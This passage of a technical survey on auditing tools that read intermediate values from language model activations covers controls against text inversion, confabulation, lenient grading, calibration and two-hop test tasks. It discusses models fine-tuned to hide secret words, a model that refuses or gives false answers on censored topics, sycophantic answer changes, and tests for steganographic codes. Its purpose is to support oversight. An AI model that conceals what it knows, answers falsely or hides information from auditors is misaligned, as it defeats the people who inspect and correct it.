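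Bauer and colleagues are less convincing on sycophancy. The safety-task researchers had collected prompts on which the model changes its answer to suit the user and then rationalises the change. They asked the oracle whether the user had influenced the answer, using ten prompts with a hint about the user's preference and ten without. From the whole response, the oracle reached an AUC of 0.60. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. Bauer and colleagues call the poor result largely an artifact of calibration, because these oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. On their own sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83. But a general tendency towards "No" would not lower the earlier AUC if it was computed from the oracle's scores rather than its yes/no answers. I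 would not put much weight on the difference between the two AUCs, because the groups used different tasks and the safety-task researchers used only twenty prompts.

### The same text in models with different weights

Keeping the text the same and changing the model is a stronger control than a text-only guesser. If the readout changes, the text alone cannot explain it.

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, did this with secret-word models, which hint at a word but never say it. They made three copies of each of four open models, one for each of the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". They then applied each original model's released NLA to its three copies without further training. When the prompt asks for the secret, the text before the model's reply is identical across the copies and contains none of the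 three words. At one token of such a prompt, the NLA described trivia about the moon for one copy of Gemma-3-12B, word puzzles about ships for another, and vocabulary for snow and ice for the third.

Across these shared prompts, the descriptions named the model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions, depending on the original model, and one of the other two words at no more than 2.8%. These rates give measured likelihood ratios to compare with the invented ones. For Gemma-3-12B, the rates are 22.2% and 0.34%, a ratio of about 65. The ratio is 50 for Llama-3.3-70B and only about 4 for Qwen2.5-7B. Gemma-3-27B's descriptions never named a wrong word. These ratios are conservative because the false hits count either of two wrong words.

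This design rules out text inversion and several other explanations. The verbalizer and the prompt are the same for all three copies, so neither the verbalizer's own knowledge nor the prompt can explain the difference. The activations must therefore differ in a way that identifies the secret. However, fine-tuning may have left a trace of "moon" throughout the activations, and the model may not use that trace at the position in question.

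That possibility may also explain why this test went much better than the one with the missing quantities. Fine-tuning on a single word probably changes the activations at many positions, whereas a model that hasn't been given the width of a swimming pool may not represent that the width is missing at every harmless fragment it writes. The two tests also used different tools. The activation oracle did pass a similar test when the safety-task researchers steered Qwen3-32B weakly towards talking like a pirate. The text barely changed, and a language model that read it did not detect the steering, but the oracle's answers reflected it.

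### What the reader already knows, and what it can work out

A verbalizer has also learned facts of its own. If it recovers "United States" from an activation, it can supply "dollar" without reading it from the target model. A text-only baseline reveals this as long as the two models have learned the same facts. To separate the two models' knowledge completely, researchers need facts that only the target model has learned.

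Li and colleagues made up such facts for their dataset, PersonaQA, which describes fictional people with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They trained the target model on biographies and interviews of these people and checked that it had learned the facts. They then had readers that had not been trained on these texts answer questions from the target model's activations.

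The results depended on whether the facts were guessable. In the first version, the attributes fit the stereotypes associated with each name, and the LatentQA reader named the right country 72% of the time. In the second version, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and the figure fell to 3%. The readers' answers matched the stereotypical attributes better than the shuffled ones that the target model had learned. In the third version, the researchers invented both the names and the attributes, and neither Patchscopes nor the LatentQA reader got any attributes right.

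The activations may not have contained the facts. A model can store someone's favourite board game in its weights without retrieving it every time the name appears. In a later version with at most ten possible values per attribute, a linear probe trained on labelled examples got only 18% to 38% right, which suggests that the activations held little of this information. The scores of zero therefore show that these readers could not supply the facts, but they may not have missed anything an ideal reader would have found.

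A reversed version of the experiment avoids this objection. Li and colleagues trained the reader, but not the target model, on the invented facts. A faithful reader should then score zero. The LatentQA reader gave the "right" answer in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes in 24% to 50%. Some of these answers were easy to guess because the lists of possible values are short, but none can reflect information in the target model.

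The safety-task researchers ran into the same problem with censored topics. Qwen3-32B has learned facts about the Tiananmen Square massacre, the persecution of Falun Gong and the detention of Uyghurs, but it refuses to discuss them or gives false answers. An auditor would want an oracle to reveal what the model is withholding, and this one distinguished sensitive topics from banal ones every time. But the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3, so it has learned the same facts. An ordinary copy of Qwen that was given only the transcript did about as well, and it gave more detail on Falun Gong and the Uyghurs. Without activations, the oracle sometimes revealed more than it did with them, apparently because its training on questions about hidden information had weakened its own censorship. The researchers tried only three sensitive prompts, but the comparison is clear enough to show that the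 oracle's true statements about Tiananmen Square were not evidence of what the target model was representing.

Li and colleagues tested older tools than the activation oracle. Karvonen and colleagues, who developed the oracle, have a partial answer to them. They had tested their oracles on secret words and on PersonaQA, where the answers come from the target model's fine-tuning and don't appear in the text. The oracles often recovered the secret words but gave few correct answers on PersonaQA. So an oracle can report something that only the target model has learned, but success on one kind of content doesn't carry over to another.

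A tool can also name the right value by doing the calculation itself. If an activation contains traces of "4", "17" and a plus sign, the tool could add them and output 21, even if the target model never computed the sum. NLAs can do a lot of computation of this kind because they write their descriptions token by token, which is a concern for studies that apply them to competition mathematics. An auditor can test for this by running the same tool on activations from a layer before the model has computed the sum, or from an untrained model given the same expression. If the tool still outputs 21, it is probably doing the addition.

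The activation oracle showed no sign of this ability in the one arithmetic test the safety-task researchers gave it. The model had to answer without written reasoning, and the oracle had to predict that answer in advance. The oracle kept predicting "10" and "12", whether the correct answer was 138 or −8369. The researchers caution that they didn't check its less likely predictions, where the right number may have ranked high.

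### Hints in the question and generous graders

An auditor who asks "Is the model hiding information about organ harvesting?" has already named the topic. If the oracle answers "yes", only the "yes" is new, and an oracle that always answers "yes" would have produced it too. In the test with the missing quantities, the oracle reported missing information in 59% of the cases where nothing was missing. An auditor can control for this by asking the same question about activations for which the answer should be no, and by asking about false alternatives as often as about the true one.

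The wording of the question can also lead an oracle away from the right answer. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, asked four oracles for the secret words of fine-tuned models. When the oracles were wrong, they wrote "secret", "password" or "yes", often repeating a word from the question, and almost never named another of the twenty secret words. Repeating a word from the question can't produce a correct answer on this task, because the secret word never appears in the question or the prompt. The same habit would produce some correct answers on a task where the question contains the answer.

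Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to answer without reading the value, because the options contain clues. In a small test with 15 questions about why a model was changing its approach, the oracle chose the right option out of four 66% of the time. A language model that saw only the options and the probed tokens, typically a full stop and "Wait", reached 47%, even though the tokens told it almost nothing. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.4, whereas comparing the oracle with blind guessing (25%) would give 2.6.

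A lenient grader can also inflate a score. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tool that reads the secret word inside the model names it exactly 60% of the time, and a guesser does so 1% of the time. If the grader also accepts related words, the rates might rise to 80% and 20%. The tool then scores higher, but a hit is weaker evidence that it read the word, because a tool that reads is only 4 times as likely as a guesser to score a hit, down from 60 times.

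In the standard scoring of Patchscopes, the researcher inserts the activation at each layer of the reader in turn, which gives 32 outputs for Llama-3.1-8B, and counts a hit if any of them contains the right answer. When Li and colleagues used one layer of the target and one layer of the reader, the average score fell from 0.38 to about 0.10, although part of the drop may come from the particular layers used. This generous scoring also explains why, on the shuffled version of PersonaQA, Patchscopes got 24% of the sports and 27% of the board games right but hardly any of the foods. There are few common sports and board games, so 32 attempts often include the right one. Audits that accept a match with any of several guesses also need to correct for the number of guesses.

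Vague answers cause a similar problem because a grader can rarely call them wrong. In the safety-task study, a language model classified 49% of the oracle's 77 answers about reasoning problems as vague or generic. Bauer and colleagues responded to this criticism with new training questions and other changes, and the score for specific answers rose from a low 0.08 to 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance.

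The fairest way to check a grader is to give it descriptions from the wrong prompts, such as a description of a geometry problem when the prompt was a logic puzzle. The share it accepts as correct measures how often it will accept a guess.

### Probes that learn the task

A probe has no built-in factual knowledge and receives no written question, but it is trained on labelled examples. If the activations have enough dimensions and the classifier is flexible enough, the probe can memorise which label goes with each input. High accuracy then reflects the probe's training rather than how the model organises its activations.

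Hewitt and Liang proposed a control for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Besides the real task, one trains the same kind of probe on a task with random labels. Each word gets an arbitrary label that it keeps throughout the dataset. Since nothing in the model corresponds to these labels, the probe can only succeed by memorising them. The difference in accuracy between the real task and the control task is the probe's selectivity:

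$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}.$$

If a probe scores 95% on the real task and 92% on the control task (invented figures), it can learn almost anything from these activations, so the 95% is little evidence that it has read the value. If the control score is 55%, memorising explains much less of the 95%. Simple probes usually have higher selectivity (a larger gap between the two scores) than complex ones, which is a reason to prefer a linear probe even when a larger one is slightly more accurate.

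A control task with random word labels can show that a probe memorises words, but it can miss other regularities that the probe exploits. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained probes to identify which of five secret words a fine-tuned model was hiding. The probes were nearly perfect, even when the model was answering an unrelated request. But activations from the same fine-tuned models appeared in both the training and the test data, so a probe could succeed by recognising the individual model instead of the word. Bersia and Gaintseva point this out and claim only that the activations contain a reliable signature of the model. To claim more, they would have had to test the probes on models whose activations were not in the training data.

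The probe result in the safety-task study has a more basic flaw, because the researchers tested the probe on the same examples they trained it on. The probe had an AUC of 0.77 on sycophancy, compared with 0.60 for the oracle on the same activations, but the researchers acknowledge that memorisation could explain the probe's score. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the oracle missed a signal in the activations.

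### Confabulated details in NLA descriptions

An NLA's description contains many statements, and some of them are usually false. For example, on the first line of a couplet about a carrot, an NLA quoted an introductory sentence that isn't in the prompt. Such statements are confabulations, which are plausible but not derived from the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from the descriptions and compare them with the text the target model had been reading. False claims were common and did not become rarer with more training, even though the reconstruction kept improving.

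Claims in NLA descriptions about the general theme of a text were right more often than claims about names, which were right more often than alleged quotations. When the text was about Korean historical records, a description might correctly mention the Joseon dynasty and then name a chronicle that the text never mentions. Most false claims were related to the topic, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for their themes. This advice is a problem for an auditor looking for an intermediate value, because values such as "spider" and "42" are specific details.

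They also looked for signs that help a reader spot false claims. They ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that recur at several tokens are more likely to be true. In another test, they deleted one claim at a time from a description and measured how much the reconstructor's error increased. Deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones, and among the false claims, deleting those related to the text increased it more than deleting unrelated ones. This tendency was too noisy to determine whether any individual claim was true.

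Both signs help to detect invented content, but neither rules out text inversion. Neighbouring activations share most of their context, so a detail that the verbalizer recovers from the text will recur from token to token. Deleting that detail will also hurt the reconstruction, because the activation does encode the text. A tool with a fixed bias can repeat an error, like the oracle that kept answering "10" and "12", and recurrence then makes the error look more credible. The researchers could check only claims about the input. There is no text to compare claims about the model's own reasoning with, so it is unknown whether those claims are false equally often.

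The descriptions might also contain a code, because the training rewards any text from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation. For example, the order of the paragraphs could stand for something while the sentences themselves mean little. Hiding information in innocent-looking text is called steganography. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for it by shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French, which changed the form of the descriptions but not their meaning. The fraction of variance explained fell only slightly each time, and the drop didn't grow during training. The fraction fell much more when they condensed a description to two or three sentences or removed its contradictions, but those edits also delete content.

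These results make it unlikely that these NLAs rely much on a private code, and they show that the reconstructor responds to what the words mean. They don't show that the words are true, because the reconstructor can receive the sentence "the text mentions a king" and respond to its meaning even when the text mentions no king.

### When a tool is silent about what is there

All the problems so far make a tool look better than it is. A tool can also fail to report a value that the activation contains, and an auditor may then take the missing report as evidence that nothing is wrong.

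Bersia and Gaintseva found that an activation oracle can be worse at naming a model's secret when it is trained on that model's own activations. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". They then trained oracles on the activations of these copies, using the same questions and answers as for an ordinary oracle. On models that had learned to give hints about their word, an oracle trained on the original model named the exact word in 94% of cases. The figure was 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret, and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. When close associations also counted as correct, the three figures rose to 99%, 86% and 51%. On models trained to refuse all questions about their secret, every oracle did worse and the differences were smaller.

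Each oracle's blind spot is specific to one word. An oracle trained on the "leaf" model could still read "moon" from other models. When Bersia and Gaintseva trained a single model to hide both words, the "leaf" oracle gave "moon" a high probability and "leaf" a low one, and the "moon" oracle did the opposite.

Probes could still identify the hidden word from the oracle's own activations near its last layer, well above the chance level of one in five. When Bersia and Gaintseva undid the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 only, the word's probability recovered more than with any other range of layers. The oracle had apparently learned to keep the word out of its answers. A plausible reason is that every training example contained a trace of "leaf" that was never part of the correct answer, so ignoring it did no harm. Bersia and Gaintseva do not claim to have found the exact mechanism,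 and they studied one model and five words.

Auditors can weigh a tool's silence in the same way as a hit, by comparing how often the tool is silent when the value is present and when it is absent. If the tools never name a word that isn't there, silence from the oracle with 94% recovery has a likelihood ratio of 0.06, which lowers the probability that the word is present from 50% to about 6%. Silence from the oracle with 35% recovery has a ratio of 0.65, which lowers it only to about 39%. To find out which case is closer to their own, auditors have to plant a value of the same kind in a copy of the model and see whether the tool finds it. They would also do well to keep a reader that never trained on the suspect model. The NLAs that recovered "moon", "ship" and "snow", for example, had trained only on the original models.

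### What calibrated confidence adds

Oracles and NLAs give every answer in the same confident tone, so a user can't tell a reading from a guess. A confidence score would help if it were calibrated, meaning answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech compared five ways to get a confidence score on the secret-word task, using four oracles, twenty words and 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. Without activations, the oracle's input would be the same for all twenty words, so no method could be right more than one time in twenty. Every method did better than that.

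The oracle's stated confidence was useless. It was nearly always high, and one oracle wrote "100" practically every time. Its AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones ranged from 0.40 to 0.53. Asking the same question twenty times with some randomness, and using the share of the most common answer as the confidence, worked much better. As few as five known secret words provided enough data to tune the randomness. Bauer and colleagues report a similar gain from agreement. On their secret-word test, the oracle was right 47% of the time overall, but 94% of the time when at least eight of ten samples agreed, which happened for about a fifth of the items.

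If the auditor can list the possible answers, the best method is to compare the probabilities the oracle gives them. This raised accuracy from 22–43% in free text to 53–65%, and the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was at least 0.92 for every oracle. The comparison also picked the right word in a third to a half of the cases where the free-text answer named none of the twenty words, so some of the oracles' apparent failures to read a value come from how the question is asked. The method requires the auditor to know the candidates, and each candidate must have the same chance of being wrong.

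Calibration concerns whether an answer is correct, but the auditor also wants to know where it came from. On the secret-word task, a correct answer can come only from the activations, so being correct also shows the source. On the spider prompt, an oracle that rebuilds the text and solves the riddle would answer "spider" in all twenty samples, with high, well-calibrated confidence. When a value can be guessed from the text, a confidence score has to be reported with the score of a text-only guesser on the same question.

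An auditor looking for a hidden objective has the least information, with neither a list of candidates nor labelled examples. In this case, Torrielli and colleagues recommend using agreement between samples mainly to decide which answers to check first. Even without labels, agreement had an AUC of 0.72 to 0.89 across the four oracles. This ranking has not been tested on objectives, and the oracles' accuracy varied by a factor of about ten even among the twenty secret words.

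## Test tasks in which the model has to compute the intermediate value

To score a reading tool, researchers need prompts for which they know the intermediate value and have reason to believe the model computes it. Secret-word models provide a known value, but the model learned that word in training and doesn't compute it from the prompt. For computed values, researchers often use two-hop questions, which chain two facts and leave the answer to the first part unstated. They call this unstated answer the bridge entity, which is the spider in the spider prompt.

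### What a task has to satisfy

The intermediate value must appear in neither the prompt nor the output. Otherwise, a tool could get it right by copying it from the prompt or by predicting the answer. The model must also answer without written reasoning, because once it has written "spider", the word is part of its input. This can be hard to ensure with commercial models. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, where CoT stands for chain of thought, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research could not switch off the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so he wrote the beginning of its reply himself and counted every response that came back with reasoning as wrong. He grants a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the interface showing it.

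The task must also block shortcuts, such as a stored link from "webs" and "legs" to 8, and the prompt must not give away the hidden value. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) gives the example of a question whose hidden value is the country where the University of Washington is located, which is easy to guess from the name. The researchers applied a text-only guesser before the experiment instead of after it. They asked two language models to guess the country from the name alone and dropped the question if either was right. They kept cases such as the International Graduate School of English, which is in South Korea.

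Greenblatt chose questions for which always guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time, and he applied the same limit to the intermediate values. He also avoided descriptions that work almost like names, such as "17th US president", which appears next to "Andrew Johnson" so often that a model may treat it as another name for him. By these standards the spider prompt is a weak test, because "the animal that spins webs" is nearly a synonym for "spider" and animals have only a few common numbers of legs.

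A wrong answer to a two-hop question is informative only if the model can state both facts separately. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) built 82,020 such questions from Wikidata. It checks that a model can name the performer of "Imagine" and the spouse of John Lennon before it counts a wrong answer about the performer's spouse as a failure to combine the two facts. It also removes questions that can be answered by a shortcut, and does so separately for each model, which makes sense because one model may have learned a shortcut that another has not.

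### Why a correct answer leaves the route open

Even a task without shortcuts rarely forces the model to take one route. The expression (3 + 5) × 4 has at least two:

$$(3+5)\times 4 = 8\times 4 = 32, \qquad (3+5)\times 4 = 12+20 = 32.$$

A model can work out 4 × (3 + 5) by multiplying out the bracket to get 12 + 20, without ever computing 8. If a tool outputs "8" for such a model, it has reported a value that the model didn't compute. If it outputs "12" and "20", a researcher who accepts only "8" will mark a correct reading as a failure. Larger numbers make it less likely that the model has memorised the result, but it could still multiply out the bracket instead of adding first.

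Longer problems can also be solved without computing the expected intermediate value. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) uses systems of equations such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and asks for 3da − 79. The obvious route is to compute da = 81 and then the answer, 164. But substituting the second equation into the question gives 6 × 51 − 142, which is also 164 and never involves 81. The researchers did find such intermediate values in the activations, which is evidence about the models they studied that the wording of the problem could not have provided.

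A model can also answer factual questions by several routes. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, expect a model to combine routes, which range from relying on words that often occur together to following a real chain of facts. They therefore tested whether the chain contributes to the answer, even if another route contributes more.

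A model can also change how it computes the same answer during training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts of the form "entity, relation, entity". The training data contained every single fact and some of the two-hop combinations. The model soon answered the combinations it had seen almost perfectly but failed on new ones, so it was relying on memory. After much longer training, it also answered new combinations of facts that it had practised combining. Someone who looked only at its answers to the training questions would have seen no difference between the two stages.

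*REALHOP* (2026) makes a similar point about questions whose evidence is in the prompt. A model may not depend on every fact in a coherent chain, and a drop in accuracy doesn't show that it does, because irrelevant text also makes a question harder. *REALHOP* therefore deletes pieces of evidence and checks whether models can still answer. On its measure of dependence on the evidence, older question sets designed to block shortcuts averaged 43.5% to 48.9%, while one of its own sets reached 88.9% to 89.9%. These deletions show that a model needs a piece of text, but not that it needs a value computed from that text.

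The logic of a task shows that computing Z is one way to get the answer, but only experiments on a model can show whether that model needs Z.

### Pairs of prompts that separate the explanations

Much of the evidence comes from comparing pairs of prompts that differ in one chosen way. Each prompt in this table forms a pair with the spider prompt, where Z is "spider" and Y is 8.

| Second prompt asks for | Z | Y | Rival explanation the pair can exclude |
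|---|---|---|---|
| legs of the animal that frightened Miss Muffet | spider | 8 | The tool responds to the words "spins webs" |
| legs of the animal that stings with its tail | scorpion | 8 | The tool reads the answer and not the animal |
| legs of the animal that makes honey | bee | 6 | The tool outputs "spider" for any question about legs |
| food of the animal that spins webs | spider | insects | The tool infers "spider" from the answer 8 or the word "legs" |

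An auditor can use the pairs to check whether the tool's output changes when Z changes and stays the same when Z stays the same. The auditor can also move the activation that is supposed to hold Z from one prompt into the other and see whether the answer changes. An activation from the bee prompt should change the answer from 8 to 6. If it doesn't, the model may not be using that activation. An activation from the scorpion prompt or the Miss Muffet prompt should leave the answer at 8. If the answer changes, the activation carries something other than the animal, or the replacement itself disrupted the model.

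None of these pairs excludes text inversion, so the comparisons still need a text-only control.

Zhang and colleagues used pairs with the same Z and different wording. They replaced the model's activation for a bridge entity with one from another fact that leads to the same entity. Early in training, this usually made the model answer incorrectly, so it encoded the entity differently in each context. As the model began to answer correctly despite the replacement, it also began to answer new combinations. Replacing the activation with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model wasn't ignoring that position. To rule out that the answer was already present at the position of the second relation, they replaced the activation there with one from a question with a different answer. The model could then get the original answer only by using the inserted entity.

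Yang and colleagues compared "the singer of 'Superstition'", which refers to Stevie Wonder, with two altered descriptions. "The singer of 'Thriller'" changes the song, while "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'" keeps the song but changes the relation. If the model relied on the title alone, the second change would make no difference. The researchers used a logit lens on the smallest LLaMA-2 model to measure the probability of the start of the intended name. This probability was higher for the original description in up to 71% of cases when they changed the song and up to 63% when they changed the relation, compared with 50% by chance. The lower figure suggests that the song title by itself accounts for part of the effect.

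If the two questions in a test are poorly chosen, the result can have two explanations. Brauer and colleagues asked questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and put meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. They then took the model's stored internal state at the filler positions from one question and inserted it into another that named a different person but added the same number. Suppose the second question is about Mozart, who died at 35, and the inserted state comes from a question about Edgar Allan Poe, who died at 40. If the model now answers 133, it may have added 93 to the inserted 40, or it may have copied the finished sum from the Poe question. If the Poe question had added 10 instead, the model would answer 133 if it used the inserted 40 and 50 if it copied the sum. Brauer and colleagues also have evidence against copying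 from sums of two facts, where inserting the state only at positions where a lens could read one of the facts produced most of the effect.

### What two-hop questions have shown

Yang and colleagues tested LLaMA-2 models, released in 2023, on TwoHopFact, a set of 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "the mother of the singer of" a song. For the first hop, they used the paired descriptions above. For the second, they altered the activation so that the lens gave the bridge entity a higher probability, and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The first-hop test succeeded in about 70% of cases and the second-hop test in 60%, compared with 50% by chance. Both succeeded in about 40%, compared with 25% by chance. Results varied widely by question type, and up to 23% of the types showed both hops in more than 80% of prompts. Larger models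 did better on the first hop but hardly any better on the second.

TwoHopFact did not remove shortcuts as strictly as later sets. SOCRATES, the 2024 set that filtered out the University of Washington, also removed questions that a direct link between the first entity and the answer might solve. The best models scored about 80% when the hidden step was a country and about 5% when it was a year. In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of multi-step reasoning, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) report that removing the shortcuts cut performance by nearly a factor of three. They also report that Patchscopes could find the bridge entity inside the model when the model reasoned through both facts, but not on questions that invited a shortcut. A good tool can therefore score badly on a test set full of shortcuts, because the value it is supposed to find isn't there.

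Filtering real-world questions can never be complete, because nobody can search all the text a large model trained on. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They taught models who was married to whom and where each spouse was born, with the two facts in separate documents, and then asked for the birthplace of someone's spouse. The training data also included 450 worked examples of the combined question for other people. The models learned the single facts and could usually combine them when reasoning in writing, but they did no better than chance without written reasoning. Training the marriages into the lower layers and the birthplaces into the upper layers didn't help. An extra training objective that rewarded the model for representing the spouse in a middle layer didn't help either.

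The same models could also combine an invented fact with a real one. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. The models could combine two invented facts when both appeared in the same training document or the same prompt. Balesni and colleagues conclude that two-hop tests can produce spurious failures as well as spurious successes. Questions that mix invented and real facts seem the most useful for testing a reading tool. No training text links Kevin to Python's creator, so the model has no memorised link to use as a shortcut, and researchers can use an ordinary large model instead of a toy one.

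Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to how a model learns single facts. Its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers just pass it to the output, so the upper layers aren't trained to look up a fact about an entity that the lower layers have identified. Their small transformer failed two-hop questions whenever the second fact had appeared only on its own in training, even though the lower layers still represented the bridge entity correctly. Such a case would be a good test for an audit, because a tool could read the right value from a model that can't use it.

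Later models do much better on natural facts. A typical question in Greenblatt's set asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium, so the model has to find 43 and then 1943. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. On three-hop questions they scored 3.9%, 7% and 34%, and on four-hop questions every model was at or near chance. The results for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro include filler, in this case counting from 1 to 300 before answering. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of the two-hop questions correctly. Many of the questions have a year as a hidden step, so the 5% on SOCRATES probably doesn't reflect a general inability to use years this way, although the questions in the two sets differ.

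In September 2026, Rohan Subramani tried longer chains on two OpenAI models in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*. One question starts from Belgrade. The model has to recall the inventor the city's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. GPT-6 Astra answered correctly every time and GPT-5.6 Sol 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade as the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube, accuracy fell to 70% for Astra and 0% for Sol. When it also described the Danube as the longest river through Einstein's birthplace, Astra fell to 20% and Sol stayed at 0%. The decline suggests that identifying Belgrade from its description takes extra work. But this was an informal test of 24 prompts, and Subramani accepts that Astra may skip some steps.

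He suspects that Astra benefits from a looped architecture, in which activations pass through the same layers more than once. Zhang and colleagues found that looping let their small transformer answer the two-hop questions it had failed. An auditor of a looped model would have to record both the layer and the pass that an activation came from.

### When the answer appears before the intermediate value

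If a model works through a chain one fact at a time, each bridge entity should become readable at an earlier layer than the facts that depend on it. Pan and colleagues cite several studies that found this order. One of them, *Hopping Too Late*, traced many wrong answers to the model identifying a bridge entity too late for the remaining layers to use it.

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that this order can reverse in longer chains. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J-6B and Llama-3-8B on questions with two to four hops that the models had answered correctly. For two-hop questions in Llama, the bridge entity became readable at layer 4.6 on average, at the end of the first entity's name, and the answer at layer 10.1, at the end of the question. For four-hop questions, the answer became readable at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. They call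 this layer-order inversion and suggest that the early layers recall many associated facts at once, including likely answers, and that later layers select among them.

The finding is less solid for GPT-J. On its four-hop questions, the answer became readable at layer 9.5 on average, after the first bridge entity at 5.4, and GPT-J had answered only 42 of these questions correctly. Patchscopes also lets the model keep computing after it receives the activation, so when an answer is "readable" at layer 4, the reading model may have worked it out from traces of the question. Its output from early layers is also noisy, but the researchers still saw the inversion in Llama's four-hop questions when they repeated the analysis with filters. They also corrupted individual activations, measured how much the probability of the right answer fell, and concluded from this that the early recall does influence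 the answer.

An auditor therefore shouldn't use the order in which values appear to accept or reject a readout. If an answer appears before its supposed intermediate value, the auditor has reason to check whether the model reached the answer by another route. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions after researchers had removed the first fact.

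### Models whose circuits are known

Researchers don't know how an ordinary model found its answer, so some build models whose computation they know in advance. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes the two main tools for this. One of them, Tracr, is a compiler that takes a program written in RASP, a small language for operations that a transformer can perform, and produces a transformer that runs it. Researchers can look up in the program which component computes which variable, but the compiled weights look very different from those that ordinary training produces.

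InterpBench reduces this difference by training a new transformer to follow the compiled one. The researchers swap a variable's value between two inputs, both in the compiled model and in the matching component of the new model, and train the new model to give the same output as the compiled one after each swap. They also penalise contributions from components outside the intended circuit. The resulting models have weights and activations closer to those of naturally trained transformers.

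Two 2026 projects extend InterpBench. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* adds descriptions of what 163 components do, across 84 circuits. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* adds eight programs, out of 30 attempted. For 21 of the others, the trained transformer failed to reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and one program didn't compile in time. The collection may therefore favour programs that a transformer can easily be trained to reproduce.

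Realistic weights give some reason to hope that results on these models carry over to ordinary ones, but they don't prove it. The penalty on outside components discourages the second routes and leftover values that make ordinary models hard to audit. The programs also process short sequences of symbols, so they are a poor test of a tool that describes activations in English. Finding the right variable in an InterpBench model is therefore easier than the task an auditor faces, though a method that fails at it probably shouldn't be trusted on a larger model.

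## Changing the value inside the model and predicting the new output

If a tool outputs "spider" and passes the controls, the value is decodable. To find out whether the model uses the value, researchers replace it partway through a forward pass and check whether the output changes to the answer they predicted.

### Interchange interventions

The replacement value can come from another run of the same model. Geiger, Lu and colleagues based a test on this idea in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). Researchers now call the operation an interchange intervention, and it takes five steps.

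1. The researcher writes down the assumed computation, here Z = f(X) and Y = g(Z), and picks a location that should hold Z, such as the residual stream after layer 20 at the word "webs".
2. They run the model on a base input, "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and check that it answers 8.
3. They run it on a source input, "The number of legs on the animal that farms aphids is", and save the activation at the matching location.
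4. They run the base input again, overwrite the activation at the chosen location with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish.
5. They make the same replacement on paper. With the base question kept and Z set to "ant", the assumed computation gives 6, and they compare this with the model's output.

The prediction combines the question from the base input with the animal from the source input. The test is stricter when the source input asks a different question. For example, if the source input asks "What does the animal that farms aphids eat?", the predicted answer is still 6. An answer of "honeydew" would mean that the saved activation carried more than the animal.

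*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual argument for interchange interventions, which take the replacement value from a real run so that the location only receives values it actually takes. Adding noise or setting the activation to zero can put the network into a state that never normally occurs, so its output reveals little about normal operation. Interchange interventions reduce this risk but do not remove it, because the rest of the network still reflects the base input.

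A single match could be luck, so researchers repeat the test over a set $D$ of base and source pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs for which the network $\mathcal N$ and the assumed computation $\mathcal H$ give the same output after the same replacement:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathcal N_{h\leftarrow h(s)}(b) = \mathcal H_{Z\leftarrow Z(s)}(b)\big].$$

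The bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In the table below, the model's outputs are invented.

| Base animal | Source animal | Predicted output | Output after the intervention | Output if the intervention did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spider | ant | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| spider | scorpion | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| spider | duck | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| ant | scorpion | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| ant | bee | 6 | 6 | 6 |

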